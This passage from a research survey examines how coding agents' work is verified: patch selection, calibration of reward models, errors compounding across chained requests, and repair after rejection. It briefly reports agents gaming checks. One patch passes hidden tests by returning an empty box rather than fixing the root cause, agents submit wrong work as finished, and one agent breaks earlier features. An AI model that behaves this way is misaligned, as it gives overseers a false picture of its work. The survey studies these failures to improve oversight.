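| *R2E-Gym*, both | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, generated tests | 16 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 65.6% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, checklist | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, model | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

In R2E-Gym, the combination solved about seven percentage points more tasks than either check alone. Combining the model with only the existing tests reached 47.4%, so the new tests contributed too. Writing more tests was a better use of computing time than making more attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the testing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%.

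The checklist beat generated tests and cost less, at about $0.29 per task compared with $0.52. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote those tests in one session, so the result doesn't show that checklists beat good tests. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that adding generated tests to the checklist score worked better than either method alone.

The checklist sometimes found problems that the benchmark's tests had missed. In Matplotlib, a charting library, saving a figure crashed because one function received no renderer, the component that draws the figure. One patch avoided the crash by returning an empty box whenever the renderer was missing. It passed the hidden tests but scored poorly on the checklist. In such disagreements, GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed criteria useful, often because a patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% redundant, too specific or unhelpful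 for other reasons. Rejecting every patch that fails a criterion would therefore discard good patches.

Choosing among patches helps less when the agents are stronger. In LLM-as-a-Verifier, Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the tasks by itself, so choosing among three models' patches added only 1.4 points to the best model's score. All these experiments also use the hidden tests to judge which choices are correct, and audits have found faults in those tests.

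A main agent normally has only one merged result, so it needs to know whether that result's score is high enough, not just which score is highest. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can be good at picking the best of several attempts but bad at judging whether an attempt is correct. The researchers trained models to read an agent's full record of work and estimate the chance that it had solved the task. Two early versions improved the choice among attempts by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. But one was much worse at separating correct attempts from wrong ones in general, and its estimates were about three times further from the true success rates. When the researchers used the two versions to reward an agent during training, the agent improved steadily with the better-calibrated version, but training collapsed with the other.

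Their final model raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing among 32 attempts. Before using such a model's score to accept a single result, a developer should check the scores against results already known to be right or wrong. If only 60% of the attempts scored near 0.9 are correct, a threshold of 0.9 will accept far more wrong results than the score suggests.

### Errors that later work builds on

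When a check wrongly accepts one step of a longer task, the next agent starts from faulty code. Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment measures what happens then. The experiment uses BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent gets each request in a new conversation, along with the code as it stood after the previous request. After each submission, hidden tests check the new request and all the earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the chain continues whether or not the tests pass.

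The researchers ran ten models through every chain eight times. Several success rates come out of this work, and they measure different things.

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| A request taken on its own, outside a chain | 95% on average |
| A request within a chain | 66–84%, depending on the model |
| A chain whose final code passes every hidden test | 51% on average |
| A chain with no failed request and no broken test along the way | 39% on average |

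The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of chains, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 39%. The fall from 95% to 51% does not by itself show that errors spread. Independent errors alone would leave about 36% of chains without a failure, as with the twenty subtasks in the serial-law example, and this is close to the 39% in the last row. More chains ended with correct code because agents sometimes repaired earlier faults.

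To measure the effect of one undetected error, the researchers restored projects to the point where an agent had submitted a wrong result as finished, then gave the agent the next request. Across five models, the next request's own tests failed 18 percentage points more often than after a correct result. But the requests that follow an error may be harder, so the researchers had three of the models attempt the same requests on the developers' correct code.

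| Model | Failure rate after a correct result | Same requests as in the last column, on the developers' code | After an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference between the last two columns, 9 to 19 points, is the fairest estimate of the harm, though for Fable 5 it could be due to chance. Harder requests explain about nine points of the original gap for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of the gap for Kimi K3.

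Agents also broke features that had worked, and this was the most common first failure in a chain. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators to cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. A decorator is a label above a function that changes how the program treats it, and each of these could register a command by itself. The next request was for a way to use all three on one function. In a new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators were only one commit old and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them so that two no longer worked alone. The new request's test passed, but two tests from the previous request failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

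The hidden tests for the previous request were not in the project, so the agent could not use them to find the fault. Running them after the new change would have caught it before anything else depended on it.

### Correct code by agents and by people

Agent code might also make later work harder, even when it is correct. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with a method called CodeThread. They took tasks from four coding benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions that each task would change. An agent rewrote those functions from a description. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the existing tests without already solving the benchmark's issue. The same agent then tried to solve the issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the original human code.

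Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Each model had one attempt per task, and some comparisons used few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 6.2 points better on its own code in one benchmark, but that comparison used only 16 tasks.

Standard measures of code complexity mostly didn't explain the drops. The clearest signals were small differences in how the agent's version validated input and handled errors. A test suite can miss such differences if it never exercises them, so some of the code that passed may not have been fully equivalent to the original.

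Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found that the main problem was faulty code. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. The agent attempts each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. Five agent programs, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results.

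Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own earlier work than when they built on the developers' code. The gap was 14.0 points when all the earlier tests had to pass too. Two-thirds of the agents' starting versions already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the tasks built on those versions ended with all tests passing. The agents weren't told to repair the inherited failures, so this low figure partly reflects faults they didn't know about. But their success rate on the new task alone was also 7.6 points lower on those versions than on the developers' code.

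The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier work passed every test and hadn't already solved the next task. Agents then did 2.7 points better on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance. Results were similar in BOBA-Bench, where the success rate on the next request averaged about one point lower on agents' code that had passed all the hidden tests than on human code. Across the 11 models, results ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

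CodeThread found larger drops, possibly because it used models from 2025 or because its first task made the agent rewrite the same functions that the next task would change. Pan and colleagues, like Cuadron and Gupta, also checked each earlier change with tests for the requested behaviour. The three studies together suggest that checking agents' code before building on it removes most of the disadvantage, but perhaps not all.

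Tests that always start from correct code overestimate how well an agent handles a long task. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) reports that most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when each round started from a completed reference program than when they built on their own work.

### One rejection and one repair

Cuadron and Gupta next tested how much an outside verdict helps. Whenever the code failed hidden tests after one of the first 19 requests, they repeated the request in a new conversation and told the agent that external verification had failed, but not what was wrong. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

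The average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. With the message, 28–60% of tests that failed for the first time passed by the end of the next request, compared with 8–30% without it.

The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out how the code functions before fixing it.

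In a separate experiment with one continuous conversation per chain, the researchers compared the requests that followed successful and failed repairs. GPT-6 Astra failed 5% of the next requests after a successful repair, about the same as after work that was correct from the start, and 28% after a failed repair. The faults that agents can repair may be the simpler ones, so the repair may not account for the whole difference. But restarting the conversation on the same faulty code, without a message, did not help.

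Agents repaired failed requests much more often when the feedback gave more detail than a bare rejection. The table compares repair rates when agents learned only that the request had failed, when they also got the names of the failing tests, and when they got the bare message again after each failed repair.

| Model and setting | One bare message | Failing tests named once | Repeated bare messages |
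|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% after four |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, new conversation | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% after four |
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 30.0% | 46.4% | 53.9% after eight |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 29.5% | 46.8% | 58.7% after eight |

In a new conversation, four bare rejections achieved less than naming the tests once. In a continuing conversation, naming them once achieved about as much as three bare rejections, and naming them again added little. The two settings used different models, so the table doesn't show how much the agent's memory of its earlier work contributed. In new conversations, naming the tests also led agents to change more code, and 12–13% of their repairs broke a test that had been passing, compared with 5–7% after a bare rejection.

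A person who tries the program can often give this kind of detail without writing a test. In the shop, "an order for two mugs shows a total of £12" gives the agent far more information than "the order page is wrong". When several agents share the work, Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending the verdict directly to the subagent that will make the repair, so that the main agent's account doesn't replace it. They did not test this with subagents.

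### The cost of false alarms

The verdicts in these repair experiments came from hidden tests, so they were close to ideal. To imitate a less reliable check, the researchers kept every rejection of a faulty submission and also rejected some correct submissions at random. Each false rejection sent the agent to repair work that was already correct. The table gives the share of 100 chains completed.

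| Model and setting | No messages | No false alarms | 10% of correct work rejected | 50% of correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same conversation | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra, new conversation | 52% | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 69% | 76% | 71% | 67% |

The settings also define completion differently. In the continuous conversation, every request had to pass in turn, after a repair if necessary, whereas with new conversations only the final code counted. With 100 chains in each cell, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

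In the continuous conversation, rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced the gain by at most two points, and rejecting half of them removed most of it. After a false alarm, agents usually changed the code but it still passed, and they broke it in fewer than 2% of cases. With new conversations, the available results show that agents broke a passing test after a false alarm in 4–11% of cases. Opus 5.5 lost its whole gain when half of its correct work was rejected, and a third of its model calls went to unnecessary repairs.

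These simulated checks never accepted wrong work, which makes them better than any model reviewer in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment. In that experiment, GPT-6 Astra rejected more correct code than the noisiest simulated check did, and still accepted much of the wrong code. Opus 5.5's few false alarms would probably do little harm, but it would miss most errors, and work on the next request would build on them.
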